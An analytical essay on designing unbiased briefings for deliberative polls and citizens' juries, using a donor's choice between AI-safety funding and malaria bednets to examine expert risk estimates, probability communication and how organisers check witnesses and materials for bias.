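If the probability is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median, spending the money on AI safety saves about 330 lives on average. If it is 5%, the AI researchers' median, the same spending saves about 4,100. Spending the money on bednets saves 2,000 lives, assuming one life saved for every $5,000. AI safety therefore saves more lives than bednets only if the risk is above about 2.4%, so a donor's choice depends on which group they consult.

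The fraction removed matters just as much:

| Probability of the event | One millionth removed | One hundred-thousandth removed | One ten-thousandth removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 33 lives | 330 lives | 3,300 lives |
| 3% | 250 lives | 2,500 lives | 25,000 lives |
| 5% | 410 lives | 4,100 lives | 41,000 lives |

The nets win throughout the left-hand column and lose throughout the right-hand one, so the choice of panel affects the result only in the middle column. Several surveys estimate the probability, but no comparable survey estimates the fraction, and its plausible range is probably wider than the one in the table. A briefing that gave four expert estimates of the risk but no estimate of what the money would achieve would look well researched while omitting half of the calculation.

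The cost of saving a life with nets also varies by country. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has in recent years put it at roughly $3,000 to $8,000. Ten million dollars would then save between about 1,250 and 3,300 people. If the AI experts' 3% is right and the stipulated fraction holds, the AI work would save about 2,500, so which option saves more lives would depend on where the nets go. The donor should use a current estimate for the country where participants live. The cost per life saved with nets is the only number in the comparison that field data can improve much.

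The example's use of 5% is also flawed. The AI researchers gave that figure for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and people can be disempowered without dying, so multiplying it by 8.2 billion deaths overstates the expected loss of life by an unknown amount. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction alone, so part of the contrast between the two panels comes from the difference in what they were estimating.

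Reducing a more probable risk can even bring a smaller benefit. LEAP's 10% for the rapid scenario refers to an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, so removing one hundred-thousandth of the risk saves at least 820 lives in expectation. The true figure would be higher, because some of those catastrophes would kill many more than a tenth. But a participant who saw "10%" next to "5%" would assume that the first was twice as bad, because the percentages don't show how many people would die.

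### Percentages, odds, words and pictures

In the tournament's survey of the public, estimates fell sharply when the organisers changed the response format and gave examples of known odds. They first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to one in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to one in 30 million.

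In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, who already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter. Grace and colleagues mention the finding as a reason for caution about their own survey, but add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

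The organisers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result which one changed the answers. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the lowest possible answer, so people who think "almost certainly not" may choose it. The examples encouraged lower answers by showing how small a probability can be. The lower answer is no more likely to be what people really thought, since most of them probably had no number in mind until they needed one.

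This experiment asked people for estimates, whereas a briefer reports other people's, but it has a lesson for briefers about comparisons. Risk communicators often compare an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one to make it easier to grasp. A 5% chance of catastrophe looks gigantic next to the chance of dying by lightning, since it is 15,000 times as large, but minor next to the chance of a coin landing heads. A briefer who uses comparisons should include some probabilities above the estimate and some below it. They should also take the comparisons from participants' lives, since an American newborn's chance of becoming president would mean little in a Malawian village.

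Verbal estimates avoid the false precision of numbers but are easy to misread. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. One listener might take that to mean 1%, and another 40%. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes an American officer named Gray, who came to believe that imprecise language about the chances of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had contributed to a serious strategic blunder.

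Experiments support Gray's regret. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people on an official scheme that assigns a range of numbers to each phrase. People understood the intended probability better from numbers, or from words and numbers together, than from words alone, and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Adding words to the numbers didn't help further. David Budescu and colleagues had earlier found that words with numbers worked better than words alone in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. That matters to the donor, whose interpreters would have to find an equivalent for "unlikely". None of these experiments concerned human extinction, though, and people can correctly understand an expert's estimate even when the estimate is wrong.

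Very small probabilities are a separate difficulty. In two experiments with chances as low as one in 10,000 of losing every point and the bonus money attached, participants mostly failed to distinguish one tiny probability from another. The people in the donor's sample may do no better. They would probably read both one in a million and one in a billion as "almost never", although the choice between AI safety and nets in the donor's problem depends on the difference.

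Medical researchers often recommend icon arrays for people who have difficulty with numbers. These are pictures of 100 or 1,000 small figures with some coloured in. The psychologists Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer found in 2009 that icon arrays helped people understand medical risks more accurately, including people who were poor with numbers. A sheet of 1,000 figures can show the superforecasters' estimate as 4 coloured figures and the AI researchers' as 50, but the amount by which the money would reduce the risk is too small to show on one sheet. At a 5% risk, the stipulated reduction is one in two million, which would need 2,000 sheets with only one coloured figure among them. At a 0.4% risk, it would need 25,000 sheets.

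It is also unclear what each figure in the picture would represent. In a drug leaflet, each one is a patient, but there is only one humanity, and asking people to imagine 1,000 copies of the world may confuse them more than the percentage does. The briefer could instead draw 100 researchers and colour in those who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In the 2023 survey, that would be between 41 and 51 of them, depending on the wording of the question. This picture shows how much researchers disagree, and its figures represent real people. But someone who glances at it could think the chance of catastrophe is 41%, so a moderator would have to ask participants to explain the picture in their own words.

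### Whether to give a number at all

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* states the opposing view in its title. AI has never caused an extinction, so experts have no past frequency to work from, and their numbers are opinions. Shendruk complains that a percentage makes such an opinion sound scientific. That effect could be strong in a village where the briefing is the only source on AI. A participant who hears "5%" from a foreign expert can't know that the same survey would have produced 10% if the question had included a few more words.

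The bednet calculation gives another reason to leave numbers out. People who are told the probability of catastrophe, but not what fraction of that risk the money would remove, may treat the probability as the benefit of spending the money, in which case giving the number would mislead them more than leaving it out.

Leaving out estimates doesn't stop participants from having some magnitude in mind. The college graduates saw no expert figure, and their answers ranged from 2% to one in 30 million depending on how the organisers asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that, before the event began, answered a question similar to the one the researchers answered. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend and picked from bands instead of writing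 a number, so the result is weak evidence about the public at large. But it shows that an interested group's estimates can be far from the specialists' even when nobody has misled the group.

Leaving out numbers also hides what the two camps disagree about. A sceptic's "very unlikely" could mean 1% or one in a billion. If it means 1%, many participants would want a good deal spent on prevention. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* remarks that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible, but it relies on a rough, unstated probability.

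The briefer could report what experts want instead of how likely they think the danger is. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This result conveys concern without a doubtful probability estimate. But it gives participants a recommendation rather than information, and the donor's money may be for something unrelated to slowing AI.

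On balance, the briefer should give numbers, though never just one. Participants will probably hear one in any case, because somebody will ask a witness, and the witness will answer with a figure that nobody has checked. The tournament is the best source for a contrast between groups, since two groups answered the same question about the same event and date. It is also old, so a newer figure should go beside it. The printed version could read:

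> Nobody can measure this danger, so these numbers are people's opinions. In 2022, AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2100. The middle answer was 30 in 1,000 among the AI experts and about 4 in 1,000 among the forecasters. A few people said there was no chance, and a few said more than 300 in 1,000. AI has since improved faster than both groups expected. In 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than one in ten people by 2100. Their middle answer was 20 in 1,000 if AI improves slowly and 100 in 1,000 if it improves fast. Nobody knows how much of the danger this money would remove, and it could be very little or none.

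Every chance is given "in 1,000" because people who compare "1 in 33" with "1 in 250" may think the second is larger. The sentence about faster improvement will make some participants more worried. A sceptic could fairly ask the briefer to add that faster progress doesn't prove greater danger, and the briefer should agree. The last two sentences need the most care in translation. Under the assumed figures, a participant who thinks that $10 million would remove the whole 30 in 1,000 risk has overestimated the benefit by a factor of 100,000.

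## How deliberative polls guard against a biased briefing

Participants would have to take a passage like that on trust unless people with rival views had checked it. Deliberative polls have a standard procedure for such checks. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes it step by step.

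### Before the participants meet

The organisers recruit people with a stake in the issue to an oversight panel, which Fishkin and Luskin call an advisory board. The donor might invite an AI safety researcher, a sceptic, someone from a net charity and a district health officer. Any of them could object if the briefing seemed slanted, so the panel protects participants from a briefer who favours one option and from a funder who pressures the briefer. It can't protect them from assumptions that all its members share. If everyone on the panel assumes that the donor has to spend the whole $10 million this year, nobody will suggest keeping half of it until experts know more about AI. The organisers also choose the panel, and a donor who wanted a particular answer could choose a weak spokesperson for the other side.

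The briefing gives the main arguments for and against each proposal, such as "At least half of the money should go to AI safety". This prevents the crudest kind of bias, leaving out the opposing case. Fishkin and Luskin also separate plain facts from the debatable claims that arguments rest on. In the donor's briefing, the claim that $10 million of research would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe is debatable, so it belongs in an argument.

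A briefing that gives three arguments for a weak proposal and three against it can create false balance, as Koehler's paired comments did. The organisers also need a rule for which proposals and views to include. Fishkin and Luskin take the proposals from debates among elites, and want the discussion to cover every point of view that a significant part of the population holds. These criteria give the donor little guidance on AI in a country like Malawi, because most of the elites who argue about AI live elsewhere and most people there have no view of it for the briefing to cover.

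The panel then checks the draft for accuracy and balance. Its members will readily spot an error or a loaded word that hurts their own side, but they have less reason to look for one that hurts somebody who isn't there. The organisers also publish the document, so outsiders can catch some of what the panel misses. This would help the donor only if the briefing came out weeks before the event, in the participants' language as well as in English.

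### During the event

A persuasive person who talks for an hour can sway a small group even if the briefing is unbiased. Trained moderators therefore keep talkative participants in check, encourage shy ones to speak, and make sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing, including those it dislikes. But the moderators work from the briefing, so if it leaves out an argument, nobody is responsible for raising it.

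In its recent polls on AI, Stanford University has replaced human moderators with a program that queues speakers, prompts quiet people and moves each video call through the agenda. A program can't nod at one answer and frown at another, as Tillson's teachers might. But when the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) surveyed Americans who had used the program to discuss AI glasses, 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may only have meant that the program kept pressing them to consider the other side. If the donor's participants lack good internet access, they could meet in person with human moderators, as people did for a poll in Tanzania.

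Participants can make up for gaps in the briefing by questioning the experts, who hold competing views. This works best for people who already know something about the subject. Someone who has only just heard of AI will mostly ask about things the briefing mentioned.

In the AI glasses poll, many of the experts came from the committee that had vetted the briefing. They were well prepared, but a vetter who overlooked an omission in the briefing will probably overlook it again when answering questions. The five experts proposed earlier for the donor's project would have the same problem, since they would both help write the briefing and answer questions about it. Adding one or two experts who did not help write it would be an easy improvement.

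The Stanford lab also let participants question a chatbot beforehand, and 56.5% of the Americans did. It drew only on the briefing materials and would not answer questions that went beyond them. This stops a chatbot from inventing facts or adding its own slant, but participants could not use it to find arguments missing from the briefing.

Participants fill in their questionnaires privately, so someone who disagrees with the group, or with a village head in it, can say so without embarrassment. They answer the first questionnaire before the organisers invite them to the event, so it records their opinions before they start reading up on the subject. Privacy doesn't stop them from guessing what the event's funders hope to hear. It also doesn't help if the questions themselves are slanted, because participants answer the same questions both times.

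Many deliberative polls also survey a control group, a separate sample that doesn't attend. Suppose a scandal about AI fills the radio news in the week of the donor's event. If support for AI safety rises by ten points in both groups, the briefing probably didn't cause the rise. But the controls see no briefing, so comparing them with participants can't separate learning from bias. A propaganda film would also produce a large difference between the groups.

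### Three polls on AI

Fishkin directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which held three deliberative polls on AI in the autumn of 2025. The main accounts of these polls come from the lab: *People Shaping AI*, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users); *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*; and a June 2026 report on AI glasses. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) adds the size of the Indian sample for the poll on glasses.

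| Poll | Participants | Organisers and partners | Who vetted the briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Stanford | Not named |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Stanford with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft | The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions, among others |
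| AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the United States and 250 in India | Meta with Stanford | An unnamed advisory committee |

In its accounts, the lab describes the companies as partners but doesn't say who paid. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the companies wanted the agents poll to improve "product market fit" and help build trust with users. These aims conflict because a company that wants to sell AI agents needs to know what people dislike about them, but would also like to announce that well-informed people are comfortable with them.

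Meta says that working with outside experts on its forums helps to "mitigate against any biases". In the agents poll, though, the outsiders weren't entirely independent. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, advised the group of companies and helped to vet the briefing. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* adds that findings from the organisation's own surveys were informing the event. None of this is improper, and it may have made the briefing better, but an organisation that helped to build an event is not in the best position to find fault with it.

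The poll on AI glasses asked participants to rate three proposals about what the glasses should record. The glasses could decide for themselves "without my involvement", they could "interrupt my experience" to ask permission, or the wearer could stay in control. Among the Americans, support for the wearer's control rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, and support for letting the glasses decide fell from 18.2% to 16.0%. The wording probably favored the wearer's control, because few people want a machine to act without their involvement and the permission option is worded as an interruption.

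All three proposals also take the point of view of someone wearing the glasses. Participants considered other people too, and some objected that constant recording would disrespect those who didn't want to be filmed. None of the proposals would have let a bystander refuse. The discussion partly corrected the framing, but participants had no way to express that correction in the questionnaire.

The topics, proposals and findings that Stanford and Meta describe for the three polls don't include catastrophic risk. The national poll took its agenda from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a home, and it left out generative AI. The briefing on glasses explained what frontier AI and wearable AI are, along with their uses and limitations. For agents, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should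 use them and where users see the most value. Participants supported giving agents repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to give final approval.

The organisers were asking about products and a state law, so leaving extinction out was reasonable. But people who hold the risk-concerned account think the danger begins with software acting on its own. They would call a briefing on agents incomplete if it mentioned only mistakes and lost privacy as drawbacks. The donor can copy the procedure of these polls, but the polls offer no tested text on AI catastrophe.

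### More favourable views after every forum

The report on AI glasses also compares ten national samples from the forums that Meta and Stanford held between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after the forum than before it. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In Nigeria the share rose from 77.2% to 88.7%, and in the 2025 American sample from 38.2% to 47.2%.

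CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes a similar result from a separate poll that did have a control group. Participants considered whether public agencies should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive after learning about these uses.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said of the 2023 forum that the shift was most notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, and that it "underscores the value of informed discussion". She may be right, since people often fear what they don't know, and a fair account of what a chatbot does could reassure them. But a briefing that dwelt on useful applications and mentioned only modest risks would produce the same shift, and would also have the most effect on newcomers, who knew nothing to set against it. The increases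 alone can't establish which explanation is right. Most of the donor's participants would also be new to AI.

The lab's other work with companies may also affect how it frames AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* invited industry leaders and researchers to a symposium in July 2026 on trust, AI literacy and the "challenges and obstacles people face in adopting AI". Calling reluctance an obstacle presupposes that people should adopt the technology. But the symposium also invited papers on risks and concerns, so the wording is only a hint about the organisers' outlook.

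Control groups could rule out some other explanations, such as a run of good news about AI, if they were large enough and the organisers published the controls' answers. The national poll had 273 controls, while the Colorado poll had 67 controls and 52 participants. With groups as small as Colorado's, chance alone would put their final answers at least ten points apart more than a quarter of the time on a question that divides people evenly. In the American report on AI glasses, the lab shows that participants and controls gave similar answers beforehand on all but two proposals, but it doesn't show how the controls answered afterwards, so readers can't tell whether their answers changed too.

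### Accusations from left and right

Critics have accused the organisers of public deliberation of steering it in opposite political directions. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner called deliberation "a power grab by the articulate class" and suspected its supporters of wanting particular policies. The best-known complaint from the left was about Our Budget, Our Economy, which was not a deliberative poll but a set of large public forums held in 2010 by the non-profit AmericaSpeaks. The economist Dean Baker criticised the discussion materials, pointed to a prominent conservative funder and called the forums a "propaganda exercise" (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010, *Is Deliberation Neutral?*).

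Baker published this in June 2010, before the forums met, so the complaint wasn't a reaction to the result. The funder's politics gave people a reason to read the materials closely, though only the materials could show whether they were biased. Baker's title accused a wider campaign of trying to cut Social Security and Medicare, which provide pensions and health insurance for older Americans. That worry is hard to answer with a balanced list of proposals. A briefing on how to close a budget deficit can give tax rises and spending cuts equal space and still rest on the premise that closing the deficit is urgent. An oversight panel won't object if all its members accept that premise. The donor could therefore give one seat to somebody who thinks the question itself is a mistake, such as a local official who believes that foreign donors should simply hand over the money.

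Gastil and colleagues thought researchers could test such suspicions, because opinion should move in the same direction at one event after another if organisers had hidden agendas and these worked. They took 65 statements on which participants in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed each of five values. Each statement also had a change score, which was +15 if support had risen from 36% to 51%. For each value, the researchers then correlated the ratings with the change scores. A positive correlation meant that participants had moved towards statements expressing that value.

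| Value | Correlation with opinion change |
| --- | --- |
| Liberalism (as opposed to conservatism) | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders) | 0.21 |
| Sustainability (protecting future generations) | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 |
| Collectivism | 0.11 |

Participants did not move left or right overall. They became somewhat more cosmopolitan, but a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the change scores. The result for egalitarianism was marginally significant. Gastil and colleagues also call the result for collectivism marginally significant, at p = 0.09, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give a p-value of about 0.19, so this finding is weaker than they suggest.

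The pattern was stronger for the 25 statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs. For these, the correlation was 0.43 with cosmopolitanism and 0.53 with collectivism. That could mean participants learned something true, or that the briefings contained facts chosen by people with a cosmopolitan outlook. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and 25 statements is a very small sample.

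They acknowledged other limits of the study. Stanford had published only the statements on which opinion changed significantly, so they couldn't tell how often opinion stayed the same. The sample was also too small to detect a slight lean to the left or right. The 65 results are not fully independent, because many of the statements came from the same polls, where participants had read the same briefing.

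The study is better evidence about the method than about any single briefing, because a briefing that leaned left in one poll and one that leaned right in another would cancel out and make the average look neutral. It also can't be used to answer Baker, because the AmericaSpeaks forums weren't deliberative polls. The cosmopolitan drift is the most relevant result for the donor. Work on AI safety is meant to protect people everywhere, while the nets would go to the participants' own country, so discussion might raise support for AI safety a little even with a fair briefing. A drift towards equality might favour the nets. Neither effect is well enough established for the donor to adjust the poll's result for it.

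### Fishkin's defence, and what ratings can show

Fishkin and Luskin argue that people change their minds in deliberative polls because they learn. The participants who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the overall change, and people's social backgrounds hardly predict which way their views move. In a 1999 Australian poll on whether to become a republic, the share who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%.

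If the participants who learn the most also change their views the most, that is good evidence that they aren't just following the most vocal participant, but weaker evidence that the briefing was fair. A briefing can be slanted even if every fact in it is true, and those who studied it hardest would score best on the test and also move furthest toward its slant.

The organisers of a 2021 poll of Americans on climate and energy addressed the risk of a biased briefing in answers that Stanford published after a webinar. They said they had vetted the materials with experts of differing views, and that the speakers included representatives of the oil and gas industry. This is a real safeguard, since an oil company's representative had the knowledge and the motive to object. They also reported that all 104 small groups had moved in generally the same direction. This makes it unlikely that a few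 domineering participants caused the change, but every group had read the same briefing, so a slant in it would have moved them all together.

Someone asked the survey's organizers how to be sure it wasn't a "push poll", a poll designed to sway the people it questions. They answered that they had worked hard to get a representative sample. That doesn't address the objection, because a briefing can mislead a representative sample as easily as any other.

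Asked how they ensured that the materials and the experts' answers weren't biased, the organisers replied that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". Their figures included these:

| Participants who agreed | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The briefing materials helped to clarify their positions | 83% | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| The sessions with experts helped to clarify their positions | 77% | 87% | 73% | 67% |
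| The platform tried to make sure that people considered opposing arguments | 70% | 75% | 67% | 66% |

These ratings are fairly high, and the breakdown by party makes them more useful than an overall score. If the briefing had favored Democrats, Republicans would probably have rated it much lower than Democrats did, but the gap was only eight points. The gap for the expert sessions was 20 points, which is a reason to look at who spoke and what they said. It doesn't prove the experts were biased, since Republicans also changed their views the most and may have found the sessions uncomfortable.

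The first two questions asked whether something was valuable, but skilful propaganda can clarify a person's position very well. The organisers say they also asked about balance, which is the better question. Americans had been hearing rival claims about climate change for decades, so many would have noticed if a familiar argument was missing. The donor's participants, like patients rating a decision aid, would be much less likely to notice an omission.

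Participants' ratings of an event may depend little on how well they understood the subject. In the poll on AI glasses, 87% of American participants rated the event as valuable afterwards. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI had risen from 51.2% to 78.7%, but only 13.4% could say what kind of data large language models use, up from 12.0% at the start. The lab concluded that the event had clarified definitions but had not necessarily improved people's understanding of how AI works. Such participants can reasonably say that they enjoyed the discussion and learned from it, but their approval is poor evidence that the briefing covered what it should have.

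The donor should still ask participants to rate each half of the briefing separately, then group the ratings by how participants wanted to divide the money at the start. If those who initially wanted to spend everything on nets call the AI half a sales pitch, the briefer should find out which passages gave that impression. Top ratings from everyone would be harder to interpret, because people who have been fed well and listened to for a weekend tend to give generous ratings.

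## How citizens' juries choose witnesses and check for bias

A citizens' jury learns mostly from witnesses, who write their own talks and answer whatever the jurors ask. In a deliberative poll, an oversight panel can correct the main briefing document weeks before participants read it. Nobody can edit a witness's answer before the jurors hear it, so choosing the witnesses is the main way to control a jury's briefing. Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, note that practice varies and that people often worry about sponsors using experts to manipulate the discussion.

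### Who picks the witnesses

The officials who commission a jury often pick the experts themselves. Carson and Schecter object to this in *Choosing Expert Speakers*, drawing on their work at newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs citizens' juries. They argue that officials' own contacts may not cover every view, and that journalists are likely to suspect that the list was rigged even when it is fair.

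The usual remedy is to let an oversight panel or a committee of specialists choose the witnesses. Specialists know the field but can all overlook the same things. In 1999 such a committee chose the speakers for an Australian mini-public on genetically modified food, and the participants asked for an ethicist, a type of expert nobody on the committee had thought of. The donor's participants might likewise ask for someone who runs a clinic, or for a religious leader.

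Witnesses chosen by a panel can also withdraw at the last minute. The speakers from the drinks and packaging industries did so before a jury in 2000 on deposits for drinks containers. The organisers then told the speakers who favoured deposits to stay away too, and gave the jurors a library of written information. This kept the sides balanced, but the jurors couldn't question anyone, and one side's withdrawal had also removed the other side's witnesses. The donor could guard against this by filming every witness's talk in advance and showing the film if the witness doesn't come.

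Jurors can choose the witnesses themselves, which many writers on deliberation prefer because it takes power away from the organisers. But beginners don't know what they need to know. Carson and Schecter add that jurors may ask for celebrities, who are rarely available, or for experts who will confirm what they already think. They may also choose a witness too late for that person to come.

In South Australia, jurors considering the state's role in the nuclear industry first heard from witnesses others had chosen, then picked more from a "menu" of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. Because the names came from the inquiry, the menu already covered a wide range of positions. The session in which more than 300 people ranked the candidates was still somewhat chaotic. A jury of 20 could rank candidates more easily, but the donor would have no inquiry to take names from.

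Some political scientists would go further and let anyone testify. This would stop gatekeepers from excluding inconvenient witnesses, but jurors would hear most from whoever had the most time, money and interest in the result. An AI safety group could send ten volunteers, while a village health worker might lose a day's pay by coming. An open call for short written statements would reduce this problem, especially if the panel had to publish its reasons for excluding any.

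### Three juries on Scottish wind farms

Plans like these depend on when people are available. Three juries met in Scotland in the autumn and winter of 2013–14 to discuss onshore wind farms. One was in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby, one in Helensburgh, where a developer had proposed one, and one in Aberfeldy, which already had one. The juries had 15 to 18 members each, 47 in total, and met on two Saturdays two or three weeks apart. The project was a trial of the method, so no public body was waiting for the verdicts.

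Each jury heard five witnesses on the first Saturday. A "neutral" witness explained the background, and then two supporters and two opponents of wind farms spoke in pairs, one from each side. Talks lasted 10 to 15 minutes, with about 20 minutes of questions after each session. Witnesses answered any remaining questions by email before the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated without them.

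An oversight panel, called the Stewarding Board, listed the candidates, and the organisers tried to recruit them. They wanted the same five people at all three events, but few could manage three Saturdays in different parts of the country. They approached 25 people and recruited seven, including a Board member because they could find nobody else. Most of those who refused said they had no time, and many mentioned family or caring duties. The organisers paid expenses but no fee.

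All seven witnesses were men. The organisers had invited several women, but none could attend. Even if a panel approves a varied list, the jurors can still hear from a narrow group, because the people who accept differ from those who refuse. People with strong views or a job that depends on the subject have more reason to give up a Saturday. All three witnesses who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

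A Canadian project on the future of electricity similarly had to approach 34 people to get seven. At these rates, the donor would have to ask about 18 to 24 people to fill five seats. If concerned researchers accept more readily than sceptics, or aid workers more readily than either, the panel will be skewed even if the invitations were balanced. The donor should therefore publish the number of people invited from each side as well as the names of those who came.

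Jurors found the neutral witness's introduction helpful, but they and some of the other witnesses doubted that it was neutral, and one complaint was of "quite a slanted bias". The format made this worse because the neutral witness spoke alone, while supporters and opponents spoke in pairs, so each had a rival in the room who could object. The donor's short opening session on what AI is would have the same problem. It might be better for a concerned researcher and a sceptic to present it together, or at least to attend and correct it.

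In later interviews with the organisers, all seven witnesses said the for-and-against format was a problem. Most said it was too simple, since a complex issue has more than two sides. Three said debate was a poor way to learn and would have preferred a longer conversation with the jurors. One complained about having to "dumb down" the material. Some thought it unfair to put an industry speaker with polished slides next to a volunteer.

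The witnesses also distrusted one another, each considering their own evidence sound and the others' inaccurate or misleading. Some called the industry speakers mouthpieces, while others called academics "loose cannons" who answered to nobody. Three thought the organisers should have screened the evidence beforehand. The organisers had asked all the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did.

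These complaints come from seven people, most of whom wanted to win an argument, so they are better evidence of how witnesses feel than of how much jurors learned. Researchers who watched the juries saw jurors critically examining the witnesses' claims and asking mainly about facts, although several witnesses doubted that ordinary people could take in the material at all. Nearly all the jurors (97%) said they would take part in such a process again, while most of the witnesses said they probably wouldn't.

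About half the witnesses also thought the juries should have heard from ordinary people who lived near wind farms. Others objected that such people would only repeat what experts had written. That objection has little force against witnesses with first-hand experience, such as a mother who has nursed three children through malaria.

In a brief on the Scottish juries, ClimateXChange (2023), the research centre behind the project, stresses that an oversight panel must include people with a range of positions because it sets the scope of the evidence. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the panel, and that choice could also be biased.

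### What public reports say about witnesses

Few organisers explain how they chose their witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) examined the public reports of 23 mini-publics on climate change held in the United Kingdom since 2019. They were 16 citizens' assemblies, four panels and three juries, and together they heard 476 witnesses.

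Every report gave some information about the participants' age, sex, income or other characteristics, since the organisers wanted a group that resembled the public. None gave this kind of information about the witnesses or mentioned a target for their diversity, though four mentioned a wish for varied perspectives or affiliations. Most organisers paid participants, typically £100 to £300, but no report mentioned paying witnesses.

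Nineteen of the 23 reports named the body responsible for choosing witnesses, usually an oversight panel, but didn't properly explain its criteria. The other four didn't say how witnesses were chosen. None clearly explained how the members of the oversight bodies were chosen, or who made the final decision when these bodies disagreed. In Scotland's Climate Assembly, members of the group that identified witnesses also helped to design the event, gave evidence and commented on the draft recommendations, so a member with a mistaken view could have affected the verdict at four points.

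Only 45 of the 476 witnesses, about 9%, had spoken at more than one of the events, so the organisers weren't all calling on the same few people. The donor might find it harder to avoid relying on the same people, because fewer people know about AI catastrophe.

Roberts and colleagues looked only at public documents, and an organiser may choose a varied group of witnesses without writing it down. The review also can't show that different witnesses would have led to different verdicts, but it does show how little an outsider can check. A reader who suspects that the donor's witness list is slanted should at least be able to find out who drew it up, who refused to take part and who could veto a name.

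### Outside reviewers who sign their verdicts

The British organiser Malcolm Oswald directs Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise that designs juries with the Jefferson Center, the American non-profit whose founder invented the method. For each project, the two organisations check for bias more formally by recruiting a small panel of reviewers who know the subject but have no stake in the verdict.

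NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Data Sharing in a Pandemic Citizens' Juries*, a brief for the reviewers of three juries in 2021, describes how the reviewers check for bias. They receive 30 to 40 pages of plans and discuss them in a 90-minute call. Oswald changes the plans in response and tells the reviewers what has changed. In a second, two-hour call, they go through the jurors' materials, including the witnesses' slides, and Oswald asks witnesses to amend their slides where necessary. The reviewers look for open persuasion, gaps, and passages that are irrelevant or hard to understand. Finally, each reviewer signs a short form rating how well the design minimises bias, and the organisers publish the forms after the juries have met.

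Reviewers who sign a form put their reputations at risk. The signed form also records any disagreement, which an unsigned statement that "the panel approved the materials" would hide.

HeRC's *Oversight panel bias questionnaire* (2016) contains the forms from an earlier project. Its two juries, which each ended with 17 members, met in Manchester to discuss whether Britain's National Health Service (NHS) should create linked patient records for research, and who should have access to them. Two of the three reviewers, Mark Taylor and Peter Mills, said they were fully satisfied with the result. Mills added that "satisfied" would have been a better word, because nobody could say how low bias can go in practice.

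The third reviewer, Sarah Clement, was only "partially satisfied". Clement thought more of the material was based on the presumption that creating the records was useful, necessary and legal, which might make it hard for jurors to say no. Jurors read in the question itself that the NHS would share data only "in a good cause". The advocate against sharing also took a stronger line than the advocate for it, who was moderate. Clement couldn't tell which way this would sway the jurors, because a strong argument can persuade people or put them off.

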